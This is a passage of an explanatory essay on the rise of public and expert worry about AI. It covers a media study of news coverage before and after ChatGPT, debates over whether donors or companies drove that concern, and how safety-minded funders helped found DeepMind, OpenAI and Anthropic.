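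Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites and used software to find sentences about AI that described danger, risk, crime or deception. The last row of the table multiplies their figures.

| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after | Change |
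| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles about AI, per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4× |
| Share containing language of danger | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2× |
| Articles containing it, per month | 50 | 377 | 7.6× |

Readers saw far more frightening articles about AI mainly because coverage of AI grew so much, but the tone also changed. Two people separately classified 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand and found that the share in which AI itself was the source of the danger had risen from about a third to about two-thirds. Many of these sentences concerned specific abuses that new chatbots made easier, such as fraud and cheating at school. The share describing threats with no stated mechanism also doubled, to almost 30 per cent.

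Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the shift, and the period they studied also includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. They collected the articles through Google searches in mid-2023, which may have favoured recent articles and exaggerated the rise.

The evidence that press interest in AI follows a regular cycle is weak. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, argued that early success, philosophical criticism and disappointment had followed one another "almost to the clock" since 1958, but two turns are too few to establish a cycle. His schedule implied a slump in the late 2010s, and Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of four publications that found coverage declining after 2018. But GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT followed, and coverage reached new highs. The dip does show that journalists, like investors, could lose interest while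 the results were improving.

### Old arguments and a billion dollars

The main arguments for worry did not depend on the breakthroughs, since Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had made them by the 1960s. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 to speed up AI and turned to its dangers in 2005. They trace much of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to ideas that had circulated for years at that institute and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

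Good's paper and Bostrom's 2014 book make the same central argument, but only the book quickly found a large audience. Deep learning is one likely reason, because by 2014 people could see machines improving. Bostrom also made a much fuller case than Good did, and by then an organised community and some wealthy readers supported it.

The reasons people gave for worrying about AI are mixed evidence that breakthroughs caused the worry. Hinton and Holden Karnofsky cited recent results, though researchers' reactions to Bostrom's book also influenced Karnofsky. Bostrom said his argument did not depend on a coming breakthrough.

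Critics say donors played a larger role. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe AI safety as a community held together by shared moral beliefs and its own ways of producing knowledge. It recruits through web forums and career advice, and makes its case through forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Donations, including the money from FTX, made the community larger, and its members brought its ideas into companies, universities and government.

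David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made a much cruder version of the charge in November 2025, when he blamed American distrust of AI on propaganda funded by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He drew on the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups and traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors. As evidence that the money had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

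The blogger Matthew Adelstein replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction, the fear the billionaires talk about. The timing also counts against Sacks's argument. By late 2022 donors had been building the field for seven years, and FTX had just made its largest grants, but Americans' concern in Pew's polls jumped only after ChatGPT came out.

China has some of the world's best models and a hopeful public, which suggests that strong results don't produce worry by themselves. Sacks drew a different lesson from the gap between China and the United States, which has many possible causes.

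AIGS, a Canadian safety group, responds to similar critics by pointing to the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on making AI more capable. That comparison doesn't address their criticism, because money for data centres isn't meant to change anyone's mind about risk.

Ahmed and colleagues' account is more convincing than Sacks's because it concerns experts and officials more than the public. Donors paid for the organisations behind the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and those groups had arguments and contacts ready when politicians suddenly wanted advice. But showing how a community spreads its ideas does not show how much worry there would have been without that community, or whether the ideas are wrong.

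Companies' interest in making their products sound powerful is another possible cause of the worry. AlgorithmWatch objects to the way AI's promoters present superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Such talk helps to raise money, and a frightening product sounds valuable. But self-interest doesn't explain why Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn people, or why Altman was already discussing the danger in private emails in 2015, before OpenAI existed. It explains the volume and timing of some warnings better than the origin of the worry.

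### How worry built AI companies

The funding and the worry also helped cause the breakthroughs. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the Singularity Institute's main donor, and Thiel became the company's first investor, according to Campos and Schiff. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared what Google would do with DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of the researchers most concerned about safety, attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team.

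Amodei left after 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded research on AI risk for years, led its first investment round, of $124 million. In 2022 FTX invested about $500 million. That investment, by people who said they feared AI, was larger than everything Open Philanthropy had given by 2023 to reduce the risk.

Salon (2024) concludes that the people who warned most loudly of doom did more than anyone to start the AI race and keep it going. People who worry about AI have argued over this themselves, often about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money a little later or from someone else, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. The grant was more than a fifth of all the donations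 OpenAI says it received, but Microsoft's first investment two years later was more than seven times as large as those donations together.

These links make it harder to test whether the breakthroughs and the computing power caused the funding and the worry. OpenAI and DeepMind were two of the three groups whose ambition alarmed Kevin Scott. OpenAI was founded out of worry, yet it made ChatGPT, the product that did most to spread worry among the public, and trained it with a method that began as safety research. Investors had paid for the computing power. By 2022, the breakthroughs were both a cause and a result of the funding and the worry.

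Google would probably have kept developing the technology anyway. It hired AlexNet's makers, published the Transformer and trained BERT, and none of this depended on fear of superintelligence. But it had not offered the public anything like ChatGPT, and Ryazanov and colleagues quote a news report that its chief executive declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Without the companies that this fear helped to create, the public boom would probably have come later, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much later.
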